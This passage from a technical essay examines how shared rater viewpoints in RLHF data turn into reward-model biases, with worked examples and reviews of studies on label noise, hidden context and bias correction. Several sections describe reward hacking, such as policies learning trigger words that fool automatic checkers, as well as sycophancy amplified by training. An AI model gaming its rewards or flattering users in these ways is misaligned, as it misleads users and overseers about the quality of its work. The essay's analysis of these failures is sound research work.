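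This measure has a serious weakness. Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary. Suppose one rater gives about 95 to everything that mentions children, while another gives 10 to a parent's question about online safety and 95 to a predator's request. The second rater is more careful but would count as less consistent and more permissive, because their scores vary more within the theme and have a lower average. The 13-point difference could therefore arise partly because some raters react to the topic while others read the request.

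According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The figure in the appendix is smaller. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the abstract's figure comes from, but only the 17 changes result from filtering out inconsistent raters.

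Some verdicts would also change by chance, since most of the requests are borderline and only five people judge each one. Drawing from a random half of the raters would show how many verdicts change this way, but the appendix doesn't report that test. The evidence that inconsistent raters lean in one direction is weak.

Raters from the same group may also lean in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores, while men and people who were more educated or more liberal gave lower ones. Personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, while features of the requests explained 27%. Still, these small effects don't cancel out if a developer hires most of its raters from one group.

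#### Confident text and missed errors

The clearest evidence that raters err in the same direction comes from an older study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group of crowdworkers scored outputs for overall quality, and another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

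To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two outputs with one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the misplaced output lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

This result is directly relevant to raters who see the conversation, because raters judged text less accurate when it fit the request on screen badly, even though its accuracy didn't depend on the request. A good fit might likewise make "12%, not 14%" look clearer than it is, although Hosking and colleagues didn't test that.

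In another experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They also checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the text was assertive. The crowdworkers thought the cautious text contained more factual errors than ordinary text, while the researchers found that it contained fewer. This is a systematic error, so averaging more crowdworkers' answers wouldn't correct it.

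The researchers used their own checks as the standard of truth, and they acknowledge that these weren't strictly unbiased. The models are also from 2023. More assertive outputs also got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but that could be partly because good answers tend to sound confident.

#### Raters under strain

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that working conditions could also shift raters' judgments in the same direction. Long periods of stress or distressing material might change what a person rewards, a change they call a *rater state shift*. For instance, raters might start to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, they could shift together and still agree with each other, so checking their agreement would miss the change.

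This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no evidence that it has happened. Most public evidence of strain among such workers concerns people who moderate or label harmful content, with less about people who compare AI outputs. The same people may do both jobs, which is one way the strain could affect preference data.

### Consistent answers to a different question

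Repeating a rating, or asking a second rater, can show whether judgements are *reliable*, meaning that the same question gets the same answer. A judgement is *valid* if it measures what the developer wants to know. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can detect unreliable ratings but not reliable ratings of the wrong thing. One rater might take "helpful" to mean informative, another might take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third might look for practical steps. Each could still give a reply the same score they gave it a year earlier.

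Agreement between raters has the same limitation. The researchers agreed on 95% of the summaries they had discussed, but that figure would be the same whether they had corrected each other's mistakes or talked each other into a shared standard that readers of the summaries wouldn't recognise.

Raters who see the manager's conversation could be perfectly consistent in preferring "12%, not 14%", but they would be judging whether the assistant did what the manager asked, not whether the colleague can follow the report. If the developer repeated the test three days later, they would see the same conversation and probably make the same choice.

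## How does a rater's viewpoint become a bias in the reward model?

Suppose that raters who have read the manager's complaint prefer "Sales grew by 12%, not 14%" to "Sales grew by 12%". Nobody has measured how strongly they prefer it, so the numbers in this example are invented. The words "not 14%" raise the sentence's score by 0.5 for a rater who has seen the conversation and lower it by 1.0 for a later reader.

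The Bradley-Terry formula turns these values into choices. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, so raters pick the version with the phrase 62% of the time. The sigmoid of −1.0 is 0.27, so later readers would pick it only 27% of the time. Training a reward model amounts to running the formula backwards:

learned value = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of ratings that favour the phrase

Every rating comes from someone who has read the conversation, so p is 0.62 and the reward model learns +0.5. More ratings of the same kind only make that estimate more precise. The later reader's −1.0 is far outside the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 ratings and from 0.46 to 0.54 with 10,000.

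Checking whether raters agree wouldn't give much warning either. Two raters would agree on this pair 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), which is so close to the 50% expected by chance that a developer could easily dismiss the result as noise.

### Random mistakes and different readers

Now suppose the raters are also careless, and 20% of the labels record the opposite of what the rater meant. The share favouring the phrase becomes 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.57, and the learned value shrinks to about 0.3. It is still positive. In general, if a share e of the labels flip at random:

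new p − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (old p − 0.5)

The factor (1 − 2e) stays above zero as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Random flips can therefore hide a preference in a small dataset, but they can't reverse it in a large one. With 20% of labels flipped, the developer needs about 2.7 times as many ratings to be equally sure of the sign of the preference.

Correcting for random flips wouldn't help the manager's colleague. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes a version of DPO that allows for a known flip rate, which developers would have to tune in practice. A perfect correction would restore the learned value from 0.3 to 0.5, which reflects the raters' views more accurately but is further from what later readers want.

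To reverse the sign, the developer needs ratings from later readers. If they supply a share w of the ratings, p is roughly 0.62 − 0.35w, which falls to 0.5 when w is about 35%. Below that share, the reward model still gives the phrase a positive value. Even when half the ratings come from later readers, the learned value is only −0.22.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same kind of algebra for their hypothesis about raters under strain. In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of ratings, and in those ratings raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply, so the overall share choosing it rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. This shift would be just as large if every rater worked alone. When raters influence each other or share conditions, their ratings also give the developer less information than the same number of independent ratings would. For example,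 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. These figures are also hypothetical.

### What training does with a small preference

A learned value of +0.5 is modest, but training can turn it into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about the best possible policy, meaning the one that earns the most reward after paying the penalty for moving away from the original model:

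new probability of an output = original probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Here r is the output's score, β sets the size of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (In Shapira et al., β is the inverse of this quantity.) For two outputs that differ only in the phrase, Z cancels, and the odds of using the phrase grow by a factor of exp(0.5 / β).

Suppose the original model uses the phrase 20% of the time after a correction, so the odds are 0.25, and β is also 0.25. The factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. This raises the odds to 1.85, so the trained model uses the phrase about 65% of the time. With the later reader's value, the factor would be exp(−4), or about 0.018, and the trained model would use the phrase about 0.5% of the time.

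| Source of the ratings | Share favouring the phrase | Learned value | Use of the phrase after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the conversation | 62% | +0.50 | 65% |
| The same raters, with 20% of labels flipped at random | 57% | +0.30 | 45% |
| 80% raters in the conversation, 20% later readers | 55% | +0.21 | 36% |
| 65% raters in the conversation, 35% later readers | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% of each | 45% | −0.22 | 9% |
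| Later readers only | 27% | −1.00 | 0.5% |

The size of the increase depends heavily on β. The phrase would rise to only 29% if β were 1, but to 97% if β were 0.1. The increase also depends on how often the original model used the phrase, since training mostly reweights what the model already does. With β at 0.25, a phrase that the original model used 1% of the time would reach only about 7%.

Small shifts in the ratings can also have visible effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the learned value. With β at 0.25, that would raise a habit's frequency from 20% to 29%.

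Some developers use a reward model without further training. They have the policy write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. In the example, they would keep a draft with "not 14%" whenever there is one. With four otherwise equal drafts, the phrase appears in 59% of the final outputs (1 − 0.8⁴), and with ten drafts in 89%. A learned value of +0.01 would have the same effect as +0.5, because only the order of the scores matters. Real drafts differ in other ways, which would weaken the effect.

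#### What the example assumes

The calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that:

- the phrase has the same value for everyone in a group, in every document
- raters choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts
- the reward model fits unlimited ratings perfectly
- training reaches the best possible policy.

Not all later readers will dislike the phrase, since some may have seen the earlier draft. If the phrase's value varies between outputs, how strongly people react matters as well as how many do. Shapira and colleagues show that a few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences in the average learned score.

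A real reward model also learns from all its preference pairs together. Acknowledging a correction is polite in a chat reply, and a model that learns to reward it there may also reward it in a document. This could make the bias larger than training on the document ratings alone would, though that is a guess.

Shapira and colleagues make similar idealising assumptions, but they also tested whether the direction of a reward model's preference predicts the direction of the change. They studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They sorted prompts by whether existing reward models gave higher average scores to agreement or to correction, and then had those models pick the best of several drafts. Picking from more drafts increased sycophancy where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it where they favoured correction. This result supports the general mechanism but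 does not measure the true size of the manager's +0.5.

They also share Lambert's concern that sycophancy gets worse when people rate replies to their own prompts. The same could happen when people rate replies to their own corrections, since someone who has just typed "it's 12%" may be especially pleased to see the correction acknowledged. No experiment has tested either idea yet.

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra use the broader term "objective mismatch" for cases like this, where a reward model's scores diverge from the results that people care about. In one of their examples, a reward model overvalues phrases that don't benefit users, and the model being trained learns to overuse them.

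### When the data mix viewpoints without recording them

A reward model normally receives the conversation along with the output, so it can learn that "not 14%" earns a higher score only when it follows a correction. It receives no information about who was judging or where they thought the text would go.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. This can include a rater's income, the day of the week or a private interpretation of the word "helpful". The paper proves that a reward model trained on such data in effect ranks outputs by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning against each option in the set, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The proof assumes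 that data is unlimited and that every pair of outputs comes up equally often.

Here is an invented case with three versions of the manager's sentence. Raters in the conversation supply 60% of the ratings and later readers supply 40%, but the dataset doesn't record which group each rating came from. Unlike in the earlier example, everyone always picks the version that is worth more to them.

| Version | Value in the conversation | Value to a later reader | Average value | Borda count |
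|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sales grew by 12%, not 14%" | 1 | −3 | −0.6 | 0.57 |
| "Sales grew by 12% (corrected)" | 0.5 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.50 |
| "Sales grew by 12%" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

The first version wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57. The reward model ranks it first, although it has the lowest average value. The model's whole ranking is the reverse of the order by average value, because each choice records which version someone prefers but not by how much, so a mild preference among 60% of people outweighs a strong dislike among the other 40%.

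In a more serious example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks students whether they want its college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers come from richer families and would slightly prefer to read about something else. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which does the most harm to the few students who depend on it.

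An output's rank can also depend on which other outputs the developer included in the comparisons. In an example from the paper's proof, option A has an average value of 6 and option B has 2.8, and 60% of raters prefer A to B. The reward model still ranks B higher, with a Borda count of 0.60 to A's 0.57, because B beats a weak third option 90% of the time and A beats it only 60% of the time.

#### What more comparisons can't reveal

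The reward model still ranks outputs by their average value if the hidden context acts like random error, adding independent noise to each output's value with the same distribution and an average of zero. A rater's memory of the 14% doesn't meet that condition, because it raises the value of only one version.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half the ratings come from each group. In one possible world, the phrase is worth +3 in the conversation and −1 to a later reader, for an average of +1. In another, it is worth +1 and −3, for an average of −1. If people always choose what they value more, both worlds produce an even split, so the developer couldn't distinguish them even with unlimited ratings.

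The researchers tested mixed viewpoints with Anthropic's public preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the pairs by the other standard, so that the prompt wouldn't indicate which standard applied. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful reply to a trick prompt above a safe one. The rate was 52% for the model trained on helpfulness labels, 4% for the one trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the one trained on both.

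Their alternative reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each output, could detect that the combined data contained conflicting standards. But it can only find disagreements that are in the data. If every rater has read the manager's conversation, the ratings don't include the colleague's view, so the method can't detect that the colleague would disagree.

### What raters believe will happen next

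A rater's viewpoint also includes expectations about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly. A rater who wrongly expects perfect driving will prefer the short road, and a car that learns from this rating may drive off the cliff.

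Their model replaces the value of an action under perfect play with its value under the policy the rater imagines. The ideal belief, by their definition, is whichever one leads to the best policy after training. That may differ from a belief in a perfect AI, since the trained AI will have limits. If a rater's estimate of one action's value is off by δ from the ideal, the trained policy loses at most:

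δ / (1 − γ)

As in the earlier analysis of hindsight, γ is the weight on each later step. With γ at 0.9, a 2-point error in judging one action could lead to a total loss of up to 20 points. The proof covers a simple setting in which raters compare single steps without noise and the policy follows every preference.

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs. The simulated rater held a belief, sometimes wrong, about how often the agent moved at random. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. For example, when the agent never moved at random, a rater who knew this produced an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for one who assumed a rate of 50%. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better with a rater who assumed no random moves (3.1) than with one who knew the true rate (1.5), so accurate beliefs seem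 to help in general but not always.

The researchers also had people compare videos of fast and cautious driving. Some had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crashes preferred cautious driving more often than those who saw the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because others failed quality checks, and used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The result is reasonable evidence that beliefs can shift ratings, but weak evidence about how much they do in practice.

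This theory is about what the AI can do, but a similar belief about who reads its output could easily affect how raters judge the manager's report. A rater who assumes somebody will tidy the draft before it goes out has little reason to mark down "not 14%". The rating would then depend on a future the rater has imagined, as foresight value did in the shopping experiment. If most raters imagine the same future, their errors will be in the same direction.

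### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers have tested random errors far more than systematic ones. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran the most detailed study of preference labels, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct, corrupted some of them, and trained a smaller model on the result with DPO. They then measured how often the trained model's outputs beat those of the model it started from.

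Each extra 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at an error rate of 45%. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model generally didn't protect training from the errors.

Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of error did similar harm at the same rate: random flips, mistakes that are more likely when two outputs are close in quality, and random noise in the scores. None of the three favoured any feature of the text, so their conclusion that the rate matters and the type doesn't is too broad. The noise in the scores, for example, came from the same distribution for both outputs, so any shared bias cancelled when the researchers subtracted one score from the other. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when raters consistently reward a phrase.

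Two other studies of random labels fit the algebra well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels in four preference datasets. Over a range of flip rates, reward models still ranked the right output higher, but their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 0.804 on a standard test with 25% random labels, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532 with 100%, where guessing would score 0.5. About half of all random labels are correct by chance, which helps explain the 75% result.

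*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that reward models are very robust to a "systematic shift", but there the term means a calibration error in how raters use the scale. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated people who consistently score up to 2 points too high or too low, and found that this hurt more than random noise. The results probably differ because the multi-judge system predicts the ratings themselves, whereas a constant shift cancels out when two responses are compared. Neither study tested raters who give extra credit to one kind of wording, which is what the manager's case requires. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes a little closer by modelling preference flips whose probability depends on the content of the pair.

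#### Errors that favour a feature

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added labels that consistently favoured one format. They removed every preference pair containing a list from a dataset, then added pairs of nearly identical answers in which the preferred one had a list and the other didn't. The added pairs made up just 0.7% of the data, but the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

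This 0.7% and the 35% in the invented example are shares of different things. In the example, later readers had to supply 35% of the ratings that bear on the phrase to change the sign. Zhang and colleagues' 0.7% is a share of the whole dataset, but it made up nearly all the evidence about lists because they had removed the other pairs with lists. Few pairs in a real dataset are likely to differ mainly in whether they mention a superseded figure, so a small number of biased ratings could determine the sign, and a small number from later readers could reverse it.

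Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with these reward models, and DPO made lists and bold text more common. This happened even with the reward model trained without the added pairs, so the added bias can't explain all of the increase. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found similar imbalances in the training data of real reward models.

Further evidence comes from reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, which reward a model for a correct answer or a working program. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. For random errors, they give the same shrinking factor as above, which is 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections. If both rates are 20%, the factor is 0.6.

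In one study, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Random errors can do more damage than this. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped, and in a different study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly on arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly slowed learning. So did a checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the model learned to avoid the format. The damage came from checkers that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word:

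- With "Certainly", the model opened its answers with the word and still did mostly correct working, but its accuracy stopped improving too early.
- With "python", it learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

The outcome depended on how often the model already used the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour went with correct answers, not on the checker's initial error rate. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, although the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start.

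"Not 14%" is more like "Certainly" than "python", because a sentence can include it and still be true. That may make the habit hard to remove by accident. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker for some of the training steps, accuracy often recovered, but in most cases the model kept the trigger word and learned to use it alongside correct reasoning. A developer who added a fact-check to the training might likewise improve accuracy without removing the habit.

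These checkers give full marks for a single word, a much cruder error than a 62% preference, and no human rater took part. The experiments show that a rewarded feature can spread even when few early rewards are wrong, but not how far a rater's mild preference would spread.

The same limit on what more data can reveal applies here. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that what a developer observes during such training is in general not enough to detect the errors that a checker accepts. The developer also needs information from audits about which answers are correct. In the example of the manager's report, asking the colleague would serve as the audit.

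## Can the bias be found and removed after the ratings are collected?

By the time a developer looks for a bias, the ratings have usually been collected and a reward model has learned from them. To fix the bias, the developer has to find out which features of a text the reward model overrates, then change the data, the scores or the weight of each rating.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the study that reported the training-data imbalances, also tested directly for overrated features. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove the jargon. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each of five features, then had reward models and people choose between the answers in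 each pair.

They report two measures:

- The *skew* is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature.
- The *miscalibration rate* is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people.

The table gives averages for four reward models. The last two columns show the effect of the paper's remedy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

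| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Change in models' skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-like structure | 89.5% | About the same | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
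| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Before the remedy, the average miscalibration rate was 39.4%. It was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, about 40% for sycophancy and about 13% for structure. For jargon, two unrelated sets of choices with these skews would conflict in 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209), so the reward models were no better than unrelated choices at predicting which jargon-filled answers people would like.

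The miscalibration rate is less reliable for length and sycophancy, because the three people often disagreed. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. People probably do prefer shorter answers overall, but their verdict on any one pair is close to random.

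Skew can also make a mild preference look extreme. Suppose a reward model has learned the invented value of +0.5 for "not 14%". It scores the phrase higher in every pair, so its skew is 100%, although it correctly predicts that 62% of raters will choose the phrase. This exaggeration can't explain the results for length and jargon, where people preferred the opposite of what the skew showed.

#### Tracing and correcting the preference

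All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list-like structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The researchers suspect that reward models exaggerate such imbalances. For jargon, though, the models may have learned the data's pattern fairly accurately, since their skew of 47.5% isn't far from the data's 54.4%. Jargon in ordinary data may often come with real expertise, whereas the test pairs add only jargon. The researchers didn't retrain a reward model without the imbalance, so they have shown only a correlation between the imbalance and the models' bias.

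To correct this, they trained the reward model further on counterfactual examples. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labelled as rejected. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

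Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. It got slightly worse for structure and sycophancy, though that change could be chance. The losing answer in the new pairs always has the feature, so training on them can only lower a reward model's preference for it. That is the wrong correction if the model's preference is no stronger than people's.

### The benchmark has a viewpoint too

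The people in this study also judged answers in a particular context. For four of the features, crowdworkers read one question that somebody else had asked, chose between two answers on screen and explained their choice. For vagueness, three of the researchers judged the answers. None of these people had to use the answers, and there was no earlier conversation to read.

A low miscalibration rate therefore means only that the reward model agrees with these judges. Structure had the lowest rate because people favoured lists as much as the reward models did. If lists make answers look better organised than they are, people and reward models could both be wrong and the test would not detect it. The same would happen with "12%, not 14%" if the judges had read the manager's complaint.

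Some corrections move a reward model closer to the requester's view. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous AI models and choose one. They use the votes to calculate how often one AI model should beat another, shift the reward scores to match, and retrain the reward model on the relabelled pairs. This raised one reward model's score on the chat part of a benchmark from 68.7 to 73.9. But the voters wrote the prompts themselves, so matching their votes wouldn't remove a bias that comes from knowing the conversation.

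Newer methods can suggest features that nobody thought to test. From 50 pairs of responses, *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases in a reward model, including redundant elaboration, polished language and quantified uncertainty. Somebody still has to decide which of these are faults, because a statement of uncertainty that one reader considers padding may be useful to another.

### What happens when a developer penalises length?

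Reward models often favour longer answers, so developers have tried subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when they do. They trained a small Llama model with this score:

new score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 8, a caveat of 15 tokens (words or parts of words) adds a penalty of 1.2 points. The table shows averages over four training runs for each value of λ.

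| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of responses, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct answers, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers, open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Model's stated confidence in its trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the model also got more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Before training, it had answered 56% correctly with 81% confidence, so the penalty, rather than training in general, seems to have caused the change.

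Suppressing one feature pushes training towards another that the reward model also favours, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. For example, a length penalty makes it more rewarding to drop caveats, because caveats take up tokens and reward models tend to score confident text highly.

The fall in accuracy is better established than this explanation. Confidence rose by only four points, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether confident wording was raising the trained model's reward. Training for brevity might have damaged its open answers in some other way. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used only one reward model and one policy.

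Substitution could easily happen with the manager's report. If raters like "not 14%" because it shows that the assistant made the correction, a penalty on those words might lead the policy to write "12% (corrected)" or "the updated figure is 12%", which would puzzle the colleague just as much.

#### When the extra length is useful

Longer answers sometimes get higher scores because they contain more useful information, so a correction that removes all the credit for length also removes some of the credit for that information.

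The right length also depends on the reader. If a correction is based on the judgements of people who know the conversation, it could remove background that a later reader needs, such as the warning about double-counting.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest training several policies with partial corrections, each removing a different fraction of length's contribution. If a partial correction improves results, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful.

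They also retested two published length corrections on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of several answers. One correction fits a curve that predicts an answer's score from its length, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score. On a set of general prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

But that correlation combines answers to different questions. A question about the capital of France needs a few words and one about mortgages needs a few hundred, so the curve may mostly reflect which questions need long answers. Picking the best answer depends only on differences between answers to the same question. After the correction, when answers to the same question were compared, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on the general prompts and longer ones on maths problems. In seven of those eight cases, the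 lean was stronger than before. Answer quality on the general prompts fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and one model's choices on the maths problems became 3.6 points less accurate.

The other correction, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), compares long and short answers to the same question, finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates them, and removes it. This reduced the length bias between answers to the same question on the general prompts for all five reward models, and improved the answers chosen by four of them.

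Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't, in general, show whether a correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer, because the same corrected reward model can help one starting policy and harm another. Developers have to train a policy with the corrected model, or use it to pick answers, and then measure other features as well as the one they corrected. The researchers surveyed 30 published works, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced.

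### Giving some ratings less weight

Developers can also discard or down-weight ratings that look unreliable, without changing the reward model's design. Ghafouri and colleagues proposed filtering out inconsistent raters but left open whether this would improve reward models. Two later studies are relevant, though neither tests exactly that.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every pair has one underlying true preference. Their method estimates those preferences from the ratings, calculates how often each rater agrees with the estimates, uses that to improve the estimates, and repeats. It then drops pairs that look like ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

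With DPO and a Llama model, this raised the win rate on one benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a stronger Qwen model, the rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were larger with another training method that had been unstable on one of the datasets. In the Llama test, just dropping the pairs raters had felt least confident about gave about half the improvement. The study trained policies directly, so it doesn't show what would happen to a separate reward model. AI judges did the scoring, so the results are weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

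The method also gives more weight to preferences that come from a shared viewpoint. If five equally reliable raters all prefer "12%, not 14%", the pair gets a weight of 0.88. If one of them judges as the colleague would and disagrees, the weight falls to 0.64. If that rater keeps disagreeing for the same reason, the method will estimate that they are unreliable and give their ratings even less weight.

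In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models by weighting individual preference pairs rather than raters. They start with a small target set that already has the kind of labels the developer wants. They then estimate how slightly changing each training pair's weight would affect the reward model's performance on that set, and adjust the weights accordingly.

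They applied it to about 156,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, with a target set of 6,796 science, maths and coding pairs labelled by qualified people or automatic checkers. On separate test pairs, the weighted reward model's loss was 0.578, 15% lower than without weighting. The unweighted model's loss of about 0.68 was barely better than the 0.693 that comes from predicting 50% for every pair.

This is good evidence that reweighting can adapt a reward model to a different standard if someone has already labelled examples by that standard. For the manager's report, those labels would have to come from later readers. Even then, the weights can't go below zero, so if every training pair that tests the phrase favours it, reweighting can remove the influence of those pairs but can't turn them into evidence against the phrase.

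### Training losses that tolerate wrong labels

Noise-tolerant losses change how training responds to labels that might be wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compare several of these losses for DPO and add their own, RW-DPO. The table covers five of them, including rDPO from *Provably Robust DPO*.

| Method | What it does about wrong labels | What it relies on |
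|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Treats every label as slightly uncertain | One error rate for all pairs |
| rDPO | Corrects for the average effect of flipped labels | A known error rate |
| ROPO | Down-weights or discards suspect pairs, but never reverses them | Enough good pairs among those it keeps |
| FA-DPO | Predicts from a pair's features how likely its label is to be wrong | A correct model of how errors arise |
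| RW-DPO | Down-weights or reverses labels that the trained model contradicts | Mostly reliable labels |

RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight w:

probability of the recorded label = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Here p is the trained model's probability that the recorded choice is the true preference. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 removes its effect and 0 reverses it. All weights start at 1 and fall only for labels with a low enough p. In tests with 10–30% of labels flipped, the method's win rate didn't fall as errors increased, and it beat ordinary DPO trained on clean labels.

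But one label per pair reveals little about whether that label is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true gap d between the two scores, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge at least this share of labels:

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The limit is 5% for a gap of 3 but 38% for a gap of 0.5, like the one in the manager's example, so a label that goes against a mild preference could easily be an honest choice.

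You also can't tell from the data whether the majority or the minority is wrong, because the formula fits equally well if you reverse every label and replace every w with 1 − w. Luo and colleagues deal with this by starting from an ordinary DPO model, which amounts to trusting most of the labels. But if most raters prefer "12%, not 14%" because they have read the complaint, the minority who judge as the colleague would seem to be wrong, and RW-DPO would reverse that minority's labels if the majority were strong enough.

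### A test for phrases that refer back to the conversation

No published test seems to have used the paired-feature method on phrases like "not 14%". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used only single questions, and its researchers list this as a limitation. A version for artefacts could work like this:

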